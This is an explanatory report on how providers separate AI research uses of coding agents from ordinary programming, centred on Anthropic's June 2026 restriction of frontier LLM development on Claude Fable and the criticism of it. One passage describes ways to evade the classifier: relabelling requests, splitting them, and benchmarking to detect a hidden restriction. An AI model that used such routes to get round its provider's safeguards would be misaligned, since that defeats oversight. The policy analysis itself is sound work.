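# Telling AI research uses apart from ordinary software engineering uses of coding agents

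## Why AI research code looks like other code

A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human help. Programmers use coding agents to build websites, repair accounting software and process laboratory data. AI companies use the same agents to build their next models. AI research use means using a coding agent to build, train or improve AI models or the systems that train them. Frontier LLM development is the part of AI research use aimed at building the most capable large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude.

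A provider (the company that runs a model and can see and control requests to it) may want to restrict AI research use without restricting ordinary programming. Anthropic has tried to do this for frontier LLM development on its Claude Fable models since June 2026. Governments might want to make the same distinction in an agreement that promises a recipient (a country, company or institution) access to a model for coding. In both cases, someone has to tell the two uses apart, which is hard because most of the software that AI research runs on does jobs that other software also does.

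### What a coding agent does and what the provider sees

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. A program on the user's machine, called the harness, combines the request with standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, and the current folder's location. It sends all of this to the provider's servers. The model returns either a final message, which ends the loop, or a tool call, such as a command to print the README. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command locally, adds the output to the history, and sends the whole history back to the model. A single request can take hundreds of these rounds. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

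The provider therefore receives the user's words, the folder's name, the text of any file the agent prints, and the commands with their output. It does not receive files the agent never opens or learn what happens to the code after the session. Cloud sessions expose more. A web session of Anthropic's agent Claude Code begins by copying the user's whole repository to a machine that Anthropic manages, according to the documentation page *Data usage*.

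How long this material can be reviewed depends on the customer's contract and how the customer accesses the models. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets a 30-day retention period for the Fable and Mythos models, with a separate arrangement for eligible organizations. When customers use these models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained data stays in the cloud company's environment. Some customers of other models have contracts under which Anthropic stores no prompts or answers, but it still keeps the results of its automated safety checks.

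### The stages of building a language model

Work on a model starts with data engineering. Engineers download web pages, strip out menus and advertisements, identify the language, discard junk and remove duplicates. A search company or a price-comparison site needs the same skill.

Engineers then train the model on a cluster, a large group of specialized chips that work as one machine. The model learns to predict the next piece of text while engineers keep thousands of chips busy, save progress at intervals and restart whatever fails. Some of the code is particular to AI, such as the code that splits one model across many chips. Much of the rest is distributed systems work, familiar to anyone who has run a large online service. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave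 Claude little more than access to the cluster. Claude used a method that would apply equally to other kinds of jobs, trying one environment setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours instead of two or three days.

A training program runs on top of chip-level code, short routines that carry out the arithmetic on the chip itself. Writing these routines is performance engineering, which means measuring where the time goes, rearranging the work and measuring again. People who write video games or weather simulations do this too. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026.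 A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. The task is clearly AI research, but a programmer speeding up a video encoder would follow the same loop of rewriting, running and timing the code.

After pretraining, post-training turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions and completes tasks. Engineers show it worked examples, or let it attempt problems while a program scores the attempts. They have to build isolated environments where code can run safely, queues that feed in problems, and automatic graders. A company that tests its own software overnight already has most of these parts.

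Finally, evaluation means running the model on a set of questions, scoring the answers and charting the results. This overlaps almost completely with ordinary business use, since a bank or hospital choosing between two chatbots would write the same kind of program.

The stages of model development also share tasks. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research at a leading company. The list is modeled on the US government's database of occupations. Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage but decided against it, partly because tasks such as writing code for experiments would recur in several stages. The list also includes keeping clusters healthy and keeping a live service stable, which are ongoing work at any large internet company.

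### One program for a search engine and a training set

Code that removes duplicate web pages can look the same, line by line, whether it is for a search engine or an AI training set. About 30 percent of the pages in a large crawl are exact or near copies of pages in the other 70 percent, according to lecture slides for a university course on search (Clifton, 2020, *Web Crawling*). Copies take up a search engine's storage and computing time and are of little value to its users. In a training set, they waste computation and make a model more likely to memorize passages word for word.

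Comparing every page with every other is out of the question, because a billion pages make about 500 quadrillion pairs. The usual shortcut is MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing, which *SEDD* (2025), a paper on faster deduplication, calls the "de facto standard" in the development of large language models. In outline, with the details of each step left to helper functions, the program is this:

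```python
pages  = read_pages(SOURCE)
sets   = {p.id: shingles(p.text, size=5) for p in pages}
sigs   = {i: minhash(s, hashes=112) for i, s in sets.items()}
pairs  = share_a_band(sigs, bands=14, rows=8)
dups   = [(a, b) for a, b in pairs if agreement(sigs[a], sigs[b]) >= 0.8]
groups = connect(sigs, dups)
keep   = [choose(g, RULE) for g in groups]
write_pages(keep, DESTINATION)
```

The settings come from *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes building multilingual training sets. Line 2 cuts each page into overlapping runs of five characters, called shingles. The similarity of two pages A and B, known as Jaccard similarity, is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles across both, J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

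Line 3 shrinks each page to 112 numbers. A hash function turns every shingle on a page into a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest. Each shingle across the two pages is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall. The two pages' minima match exactly when that shingle is on both pages, so they match with probability J. The program does this with 112 different hash functions, and the share of matching numbers estimates J.

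Line 4 avoids the 500 quadrillion comparisons by cutting each page's 112 numbers into 14 bands of 8 and pairing only pages that match on at least one entire band. Two pages of similarity s match on a given band with probability s⁸, so they are paired with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 92 percent at a similarity of 0.8 and about 5 percent at 0.5. Line 5 checks each pair against the threshold, line 6 joins linked pairs into groups, and line 7 keeps one page from each group.

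Lines 2 to 6 are identical in the search engine and the training set. The other three lines differ only in the value of a name written in capitals:

| | Search engine | Training set |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | the crawler's latest pages | a crawl already filtered for quality |
| RULE | keep the page most other sites link to | keep the longest page |
| DESTINATION | the program that builds the search index | the program that turns text into training data |

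A user could keep those three values in a settings file that the agent never opens. The agent would then do the same work for either owner if asked to fix line 4.

The numerical settings are no better at distinguishing AI research from other work. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) and *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) both used three-word shingles and 64 hash functions. *SomaliWeb v1* applied them to a corpus of Somali web text and kept the longest document in each group. The other paper applied them to 13,197 prompts that people had typed to a chatbot. It tested ways to cut repetition in software that looks up documents before a model answers, and trained nothing. Its settings are still closer to those of *SomaliWeb v1* than the settings in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* are.

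Deduplication for AI training data draws on earlier work on web pages. *FOLD* (2026), a method for deduplicating data sets that keep growing, cites "Syntactic clustering of the web", a 1990s paper by Andrei Broder and colleagues, alongside the deduplication code of current training-data projects. *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (2007), by Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, describes a system that used a different kind of fingerprint for a repository of several billion pages at Google. A very large job needs more specialized code than eight lines, but size alone does not show that the code is for a language model, since search engines reached billions of pages first.

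The differences lie outside the program, in the project around it, the next program in the chain, the size of the cluster, and the owner's business. Even confirming that the data is a training set doesn't show how close the work is to frontier LLM development. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) describes an AI research use far from that frontier, in which text for an energy-sector language model was deduplicated by the same steps, with 260 hash functions in 20 bands.

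### How much of the work is engineering

Evidence suggests that researchers don't spend most of their day on ideas, though nobody has measured this well. If they did, the overlap between AI research code and other code would matter less. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed that AI companies log how their researchers divide their hours, and said that the time-tracking software still needed developing.

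The nearest substitute is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which sorts the output of its researchers' coding agents by Epoch AI's categories. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, while high-level planning remained a "minimal fraction". These figures count text that agents produced. They miss work such as thinking at a whiteboard, so they describe a researcher's day poorly, but they are a rather good record of what a provider would find in its logs.

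Anthropic describes setting direction as a "single-digit fraction" of the work, though it offers the figure as a premise in an argument, not as a measurement. In an earlier Anthropic survey, the company's engineers and researchers reported using Claude most often to fix errors and understand existing code. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) reports logged hours for one small project outside the frontier companies, a study of AI-written exam questions. Building and running the pipeline took 52.5 percent of about 80 hours, and framing the research question took 10 percent.

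Anthropic argues that agents can advance AI research even without good ideas of their own. It says that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. OpenAI is more cautious, saying that research has many bottlenecks, including computing power, so faster coding does not speed up the whole process proportionally. Even so, both companies report that agents are speeding up their research. A restriction that covered only requests for research ideas would still allow most of that help.

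One AI system can also plan the research while another writes the code. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, one AI system picks the experiments and interprets the results within a budget of 40 hours on a single chip. A separate coding agent writes the experiment code, runs the experiments and reports back. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) divides the work similarly, and instructs its AI researcher, Faraday, not to write code itself. A provider that served only the coding agent might see well-specified programming tasks and little of the reasoning behind them.

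### Why offer one kind of help and withhold the other

The main argument for withholding research help is that faster progress leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, and less time for governments to respond. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its work may help other developers build powerful systems sooner, without matching safeguards. The report also gives reasons to favor speed, including that it may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and does not settle which effect is larger. Chan and colleagues add that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. Providers also have a commercial motive to withhold help, since a customer who builds a rival model is a competitor.

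None of this is a reason to refuse to help a hospital repair its booking system. Ordinary coding help is useful almost everywhere and is a large part of what customers pay for, so a provider has good reason to keep selling it, and a government might offer it in exchange for restraint elsewhere.

Users of coding agents expect help with their whole codebase, which increasingly contains AI. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) writes as the owner of a small travel app who trained its ranking model himself and now fine-tunes models that were frontier research five years ago. He objected to Anthropic's restriction as first announced, which did not notify users when it applied. A developer who got a bad answer about a training pipeline could not tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution or the restriction had applied. Someone in his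 position wants full help with legitimate code and clear notice when the agent limits that help.

Providers usually draw the line with a classifier, a smaller automated system that decides whether a request or answer falls in a restricted category. A false positive is legitimate work that the classifier flags as restricted, such as the search engine's deduplication job. Recall is the share of restricted uses that the classifier catches. Precision is the share of flagged uses that are restricted. The base rate is the share of all requests that are restricted uses. Fallback means sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

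## How Anthropic restricts frontier model development on Claude Fable

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new language model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that intercept requests in certain risky areas. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, went only to vetted partners. One of Fable's safeguards covered frontier LLM development, and at first it weakened the model's answers without telling the user. AI researchers protested, and within two days Anthropic announced that it would replace this with a visible fallback. The restriction has stayed on the Fable models since, except while Anthropic temporarily suspended access to both models.

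### Anthropic's reasons

The reasoning goes back to the *Risk Report* of February 2026, where Anthropic listed ways its own work might speed up other developers. They might train their models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic forbids. They might benefit from leaked methods or infer them by studying Anthropic's models. Anthropic's commercial success might also draw more investment and chips into the field. The list does not include customers asking Claude to write training code, which is the use Fable restricts.

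That step came in June, with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a safety disclosure. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original wording, in which Anthropic cited "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but Anthropic argued that automatic enforcement would also hold back the developers most willing to break those terms.

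Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is not close to replacing the company's researchers and falls short of the threshold for automated AI research in the company's policy. This is compatible with the restriction, since a model can speed up engineers long before it can replace them. But it means the restriction is a precaution that applies well below that threshold.

Anthropic had also left open whether slowing other developers makes the world safer. Besides keeping democracies in the lead, it gave two technical reasons why speed might reduce risk. Advanced AI might arrive while developers still use today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely to produce dangerous goals. It might also arrive before computing hardware is most plentiful, which would limit how fast AI could improve afterward. The restriction favors slowing down, although Anthropic still says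 in the system card that it is uncertain how severe the risk is.

The card also mentions a smaller safety benefit, which is that the restriction makes other companies less likely to use Fable in their frontier research. That research would be one of the worst places for a Claude model to work if the model ever had harmful goals.

Anthropic added a national-security reason on June 11. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a spokesperson as saying that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that runs them at full speed, and that the safeguards were meant to stop Claude from eroding that lead, for example by optimizing chips that adversaries had developed. Unlike the February reason, this one would not apply to a careless American developer. Anthropic's public descriptions, however, base the restriction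 on the content of the request and don't mention the user's country or safety record.

### Weakened answers without notice

Anthropic disclosed the restriction on LLM development only in the system card. In the launch announcement, it described new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, but did not mention LLM development. Requests that these classifiers flagged would go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and users would see a notice each time.

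According to the original card, the safeguard for LLM development would be invisible, and Fable would not hand the request to another model. It would answer the request itself, with less ability. Anthropic gave three examples of how to do this:

- Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activity while it works, to push its behavior in a chosen direction.
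- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves most of the model unchanged, so the provider can attach the add-on for some requests and leave it off for others.

Besides reducing skill, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5 and what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The company reports that the model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version than without the safeguard.

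Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card. The safeguard could still affect a large share of those organizations' own traffic. If they sent an average amount of traffic, it would have affected about 30 percent of it (0.03 divided by 0.1). If they were ten times larger than average, it would have affected about 3 percent. In either case, a research group that encountered the safeguard would probably have encountered it often.

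The estimate also counts only how often the safeguard would act, and gives no figure for recall or precision.

### The reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that criticism began within hours of the release. On June 10, Anthropic apologized and told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now switch visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Developers using Anthropic's API would receive a refusal with a stated reason.

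Anthropic rewrote the system card on June 11. It now says its classifiers narrowly target frontier LLM development and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Anthropic gave no new estimate of affected traffic, so the 0.03 percent figure repeated in press reports applies only to the hidden version.

Some of those reports also confused the two versions. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* and Quiroz-Gutierrez both described the hidden version as a quiet switch to a lesser model, although the original card had ruled that out. The distinction matters to users because anyone can test Opus 4.8 to learn how good it is, but nobody outside Anthropic knew how much ability the hidden version removed.

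### Whether hiding a restriction makes it narrower

In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic apologized but defended its reasons for originally using a hidden safeguard. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. It also said that a hidden safeguard could be targeted more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

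Suppose a developer wants help splitting a model across thousands of chips, and the provider sends a notice whenever it blocks a request. The developer can call the job a physics simulation, or break it into small pieces, and use the notices to learn which versions get through. To stop this, the provider has to block similar requests too, including some from people who really are running physics simulations. Without the notices, the developer no longer learns which wording worked, and the provider can allow those similar requests.

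Hiding the restriction works only if the developer cannot detect it in some other way, and the developers Anthropic worries about most are well equipped to detect it because much of their work produces a score. When Anthropic reran its training-speedup test in June, with roughly 30 trials for each model, Mythos 5 reached an average speedup of about 70 times and Opus 4.8 about 33 times. A rival could run a similar test on Fable and Opus. If Fable beat Opus at ordinary programming but not on this test, the rival would have good reason to suspect a restriction, and could then reword the task and measure again. Each probe would need dozens of runs instead of the one that would be enough if the restriction were visible, which would hinder a company that trains frontier models but not stop it. The owner of a small travel app, like Ready, has no such test and would have to guess whether the model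 was restricted.

A provider can also make probing harder by reviewing past traffic. Anthropic uses its 30-day record of Fable traffic partly to find attacks that spread over many requests. Such a record can reveal, for example, a long run of near-identical requests, each slightly reworded after a refusal.

Events after the reversal only partly support the argument. On June 10 Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives, as its reasoning implied. By September, however, its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* ranked frontier LLM development among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. The visible classifier may never have needed a wide margin, or Anthropic may have narrowed it over the summer. Anthropic has published no figures that would show which explanation is right.

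The wording of the claim also varies. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, reports low *volumes* of false positives, but the volume can be low simply because few people do the work in question. Suppose the classifier flags 300 of every million requests, the rate Anthropic estimated for the hidden version. If half of those flags were wrong, there would be only 150 false positives per million requests, but precision would be 50 percent. An AI researcher would find that classifier unreliable, even though almost no other customer would encounter it.

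Anthropic had to weigh any precision it gained by hiding the restriction against the suspicion that hiding it caused. Mowshowitz argues that a restriction affecting 0.03 percent of requests does far more damage if it makes people doubt 3 percent of them. He would prefer a visible restriction that affected ten times as many requests. Some users were quicker to suspect Anthropic because they already distrusted it. Goldman notes that earlier in 2026, developers had complained about unannounced changes to Claude Code that they said made it worse.

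Mowshowitz also points out that every AI company limits what its models will do in ways that users cannot see, mostly through training. But training affects everyone who uses the model, so outsiders can measure its effects and publish them. The hidden safeguard acted only on selected requests, so users whose requests were unaffected could not have discovered what happened to other people's. Anthropic's technical argument for hiding the safeguard was sound in principle, but hiding it probably gave little protection against a determined rival, and it harmed honest users.

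### Objections that the reversal did not answer

Making the restriction visible settled the complaint about secrecy but did not satisfy critics who opposed the restriction itself. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, welcomed the change but said Anthropic should drop the whole category.

Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, was concerned about the effect on medical research. In posts that Goldman quotes, he imagined Fable becoming less capable whenever a cancer or Alzheimer's project reached its AI component. The examples Anthropic gave are narrower, and a laboratory training a modest model on medical images should fall outside them. They might still cover a laboratory training a large biological model across many chips, since its distributed training code would resemble a language model company's. At launch, a separate safeguard affected medical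 and biological researchers much more, because it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic had exempted itself. He said the leading lab would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would advance the frontier and concentrate power further. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he proposed the opposite rule, barring the lab with the top model from using it for frontier work while allowing everyone else to. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. But a lab in second place could use the leader's model to overtake the leader, which would advance the frontier each time. His rule would also bring more developers to the frontier, which Anthropic had warned about in February.

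But Howard was right about the asymmetry. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release. In August the company estimated that its models were speeding up its AI development, as SiliconANGLE reported. It thinks self-improving AI may become a problem once the pace of development doubles. It judged that this had not happened yet, but it was less confident than before. If faster progress is dangerous in itself, Anthropic's use of the model adds to the danger. The restriction makes sense as a safety measure only if Anthropic handles powerful models more carefully than the developers it slows down, and those developers have no reason to believe this without evidence.

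### Whether it protects a commercial lead

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, suspected that the policy had more to do with protecting Anthropic's commercial position than with safety. Writing in Interconnects, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to put visible filters on cybersecurity and biology, even oversensitive ones. But he asked why only AI research got a hidden mechanism when a classifier could have redirected those requests too. He also argued that the people the policy hurt, those who study and spread AI outside a few leading companies, help keep the technology safe. After the reversal, he credited Anthropic with correcting the policy quickly but said that this had not fully repaired the broken trust.

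Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to excuse monopolistic behavior, Goldman reports. According to Mowshowitz, Ball later credited Anthropic with fixing the mistake quickly and considered the remaining safeguards crude but basically necessary.

Anthropic's documents give the commercial reading some support. The guide for developers defines the category as requests that could help develop "competing AI models", which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. The definition does not mention safety. Another heading in the system card calls the original mechanism "competitive use safeguards". Vetted organizations can also get safeguards relaxed through verified access for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but Anthropic's help page describes no such program for frontier LLM development.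 If poor safeguards at other companies were the only concern, a developer with good ones should be able to get an exemption.

The scope of the restriction fits a commercial motive less well. Anthropic's customers can still do most of their AI work, including work on products that might compete with Anthropic's own, and developers whose requests are flagged still get a strong model. The restriction can also do little to hinder the largest competitors, since companies such as OpenAI have their own coding agents. Developers without a comparable model, including makers of open models and Chinese companies, have the most to lose. Anthropic's safety and national-security arguments both apply to some of these developers, but so does the commercial motive, so Anthropic's reason for the restriction can't be inferred from whom it affects.

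Mowshowitz expects that Anthropic had both motives, and he considers each legitimate because a company may reasonably refuse to let rivals build on its best product. He adds that without a safeguarded Fable, everyone would have had Opus, since Anthropic was not going to release Mythos to the public. That is a good answer to customers who feel deprived of something, but a weaker one to Ball, who worried that people would stop believing safety claims if companies mixed them with commercial ones.

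Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the contract term behind the restriction, a ban on using a model to create competing AI systems, is standard across the industry. But a provider can have such a ban without checking requests against it, so Anthropic's statement does not show that OpenAI or Google enforces its terms with a classifier, as Anthropic does.

### The restriction in December 2026

Anthropic has changed the fallback model and the examples since June:

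| | June 9 | June 11 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a flagged request in Anthropic's apps | Fable answers with reduced ability | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Notice to the user | No | Yes | Yes |
| Examples of restricted work | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, design of AI chips | The same | Distributed training infrastructure, design of AI chips, kernels for certain non-standard chips |
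| Estimated reach | About 0.03 percent of traffic | None given | None given |

The addition of kernels, or chip-level routines, matches the national-security argument, since chips made by a US adversary would presumably count as non-standard. But the help page does not define "non-standard", and an American start-up with its own chip might wonder whether that chip counts. The examples no longer include pretraining pipelines, a change Anthropic has not explained. Pipelines were the hardest of the original examples to tell apart from ordinary software, because search engines also collect and deduplicate web pages. Both lists are only illustrations, so the omission does not prove that Fable now helps with such pipelines, and it leaves open how well the wording works as a definition.

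The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A coding agent opens many files during a task, so a file about distributed training could trigger a block even when the user is asking for something else.

When a request is blocked in one of Anthropic's apps, Opus answers it and a notice names the model. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and it may return to Opus after that if the flagged request is still in the history. Users can turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to another model.

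On the API, Anthropic returns a refusal labeled "frontier_llm", which harmless machine learning work can also trigger, according to the guide. The request goes to another model only if the developer has set up a fallback, either by letting Anthropic choose the replacement or by naming up to three models. After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the replacement for about an hour. This avoids repeated refusals, but it also means that harmless follow-up questions may not reach Fable.

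Blocked customers now get a better substitute model than they did in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released in July, reports improvements over Opus 4.8 in several kinds of agentic coding but does not rank it above Fable 5 overall. In the revised Fable card, Anthropic had promised to substitute the most recent Opus model, but the help page still names Opus 5 for this category even though Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5.

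Anthropic charges for refusals in this category even when the model produces no output. It does the same for biology and for attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but not for cybersecurity. The company says the charge disrupts large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it applies the charge where false positives are rare.

Charging for refused requests is a weak deterrent when the requests are short. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads. At that rate, ten thousand refused requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $80, a negligible amount for a frontier developer. A single refusal late in a coding session with 200,000 tokens of history would cost $1.60, before any discount for text the system has already stored. The customer also pays for the fallback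 answer from a second model, but receives a credit for the cost of loading the conversation into that model. Ordinary programmers pay these charges too when the classifier wrongly flags their requests.

There is little public evidence about how well the restriction works. For cybersecurity, Anthropic published tests in which its classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on attack tasks, and it reported that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break them. The Fable 5 system card lists no comparable tests for frontier LLM development, so the share of those requests that the restriction catches is unknown.

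There is better evidence that Fable 5 can still do ordinary coding. With its safeguards on, it scored 80 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software repositories, against 80.3 percent for Mythos 5. The gap was larger on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent against 88 percent. About a fifth of its Terminal-Bench attempts triggered a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8, but Anthropic does not say which safeguards were responsible. Fable 5 also ranked first on FrontierSWE, whose 17 long engineering problems include designing new methods for training models. These results date from the launch and reflect all the safeguards together, so they do not show the effect of this one alone.

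The restriction has become less prominent in Anthropic's announcements. The June system card explained it in a section on new safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, has no such section in its table of contents, and its summary and introduction mention only biology and cybersecurity when they describe what Fable blocks. The November 9 announcement of Fable 5.2 also mentions only those two areas when it introduces the model's safeguards. However, the help page lists frontier LLM development as a restricted area for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

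## Defining the restricted use

A provider that restricts frontier LLM development has to define what counts as such development. Anthropic's three examples convey the general idea, but a university laboratory or a chip start-up could not tell from them whether the restriction covers its work. A fuller definition could rest on the activity the coding agent carries out, the purpose of the work, the scale of the training run it supports, the ownership of the organization using the agent, or the effect on the pace of AI progress.

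Eight cases help to compare these definitions. The right answer often depends on who wants the work and why, so each case comes with some assumed facts:

- A company that trains frontier language models wants a billing page for its subscribers.
- A small travel site trains a reranker, a model that puts search results in a better order.
- A cloud company writes a scheduler, the program that decides which jobs run on which chips, for a 5,000-chip cluster. It rents the whole cluster to a developer that is training a frontier language model.
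- A start-up writes an attention kernel for its new chip, which it plans to sell to frontier developers. Attention is the operation by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others.
- A contractor builds a training environment, a set of programming tasks with automatic graders. Frontier developers buy it so that their coding agents can practice.
- A university laboratory trains a protein language model, which learns from protein sequences instead of text, on several hundred chips.
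- Academics carry out an interpretability study, examining how an open model (one that anyone can download) works inside.
- A bank writes a test harness that puts the same questions to two chatbots and scores their answers.

If the provider wants to slow only other developers' frontier models, it should restrict the scheduler, the kernel and the training environment, and allow the other five.

### Activity

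Anthropic describes the restricted work as "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks", such as distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design and kernels for certain non-standard chips. A provider can apply most of a list like this by reading the request and the code, without finding out who the user is or what happens to the result.

But the code alone may not be enough to identify a restricted use. The blogger mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, points out that a pretraining pipeline is a data loader plus a plan for dividing up the work, and that distributed training means coordinating several chips. People write the same things for small models, and none of it carries a "scale tag" that a classifier could read. This is somewhat overstated, since code for tens of thousands of chips must handle frequent hardware failures, and its settings often specify how many chips it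 expects. The objection holds for smaller jobs. The protein laboratory is building distributed training infrastructure in the ordinary sense, so a provider that applied the list literally would restrict it.

The list also omits the training environment, which involves no cluster, chip or kernel. Anthropic could reply that the list is not exhaustive, but whether the training environment is covered would then depend on the phrase "frontier LLM development", which describes the purpose of the work.

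Lists of activities also go out of date, because techniques move from AI laboratories into ordinary products. OpenAI published CLIP, a model that matches images with text, as research in 2021, and Ready fine-tunes it for his travel app. A list written in 2021 that included such models would now restrict that app. Ready reports that start-ups now build rerankers, run their own small language models, and train embedding models, which turn text or images into numbers that software can compare. Typically, researchers publish a method, programmers package it as a free library, and cloud companies offer it as a service. By then a developer can use it without knowing much about how it works.

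Early contract terms show how broad such a rule can be. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred customers from using the services to "develop machine learning models or related technology". Taken literally, this would rule out help with building a spam filter that uses machine learning.

A provider can review its list every few months, adding new techniques and removing those that have become common. Removing a technique helps frontier developers, who still use it. But as a technique spreads, restricting it affects more ordinary users without hindering frontier developers any more than before, so at some point the restriction stops being worthwhile.

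### Purpose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all define the restricted use by purpose in their contracts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", or to support anyone else in doing so. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers to "develop models that compete with the Services", and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, still listed a ban on competitive model development in its 2026 summary. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI barred customers from using its models' output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

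Anthropic's clause is the broadest because the competing product or service does not have to be a model. Read literally, it covers the billing page, which is part of a competing service. The OpenAI and Google clauses would not cover that page, since it does not help develop a model.

OpenAI's 2025 wording is the most useful of the three to a customer because it also states what is allowed. Customers could build models mainly intended to "categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they did not distribute or sell them. They could also customize OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. The travel site could therefore train a reranker for its own use but not sell it to other travel sites.

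Anthropic's position on the same reranker is harder to work out. Its *Usage Policy* bans using Claude's output to train any AI model without authorization. *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, an Anthropic help article, first requires written permission to train or develop AI models, but then permits customers to train models that do not compete with Claude, including semantic search tools, which would probably cover the reranker. The article also prohibits using outputs as "training targets", although a customer who trained a permitted sentiment classifier on Claude's labels would be using them that way. These rules are mostly about training on Claude's answers, while the clause in the commercial terms also covers asking Claude to write the training code.

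To apply a definition by purpose, a provider has to know what the customer is building, and the customer can withhold that. The provider also has to decide what competes with it, and the answer changes whenever it launches a product. mkotlikov gives the example of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general work agent, which now overlaps with the legal software of Harvey and Legora, two companies that build on Claude. The classifier should not affect Harvey and Legora, because Anthropic limits its category to help with competing AI models, but the contract lets Anthropic suspend any customer that it reasonably believes is building a competing product.

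Competition is also a poor proxy for risk. A small homework chatbot competes with Claude without advancing the frontier, and a government laboratory could train the world's most capable model without ever selling it. A provider concerned with safety would do better to restrict work intended for "a general-purpose language model at or near the frontier", whether or not anyone plans to sell the model.

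### Scale

One way to define "frontier" is by the amount of computation used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model that someone has trained, or intends to train, with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The law sets duties for the developers of such models and does not regulate coding agents, but a provider could adopt the same threshold and restrict any work that supports a training run above it.

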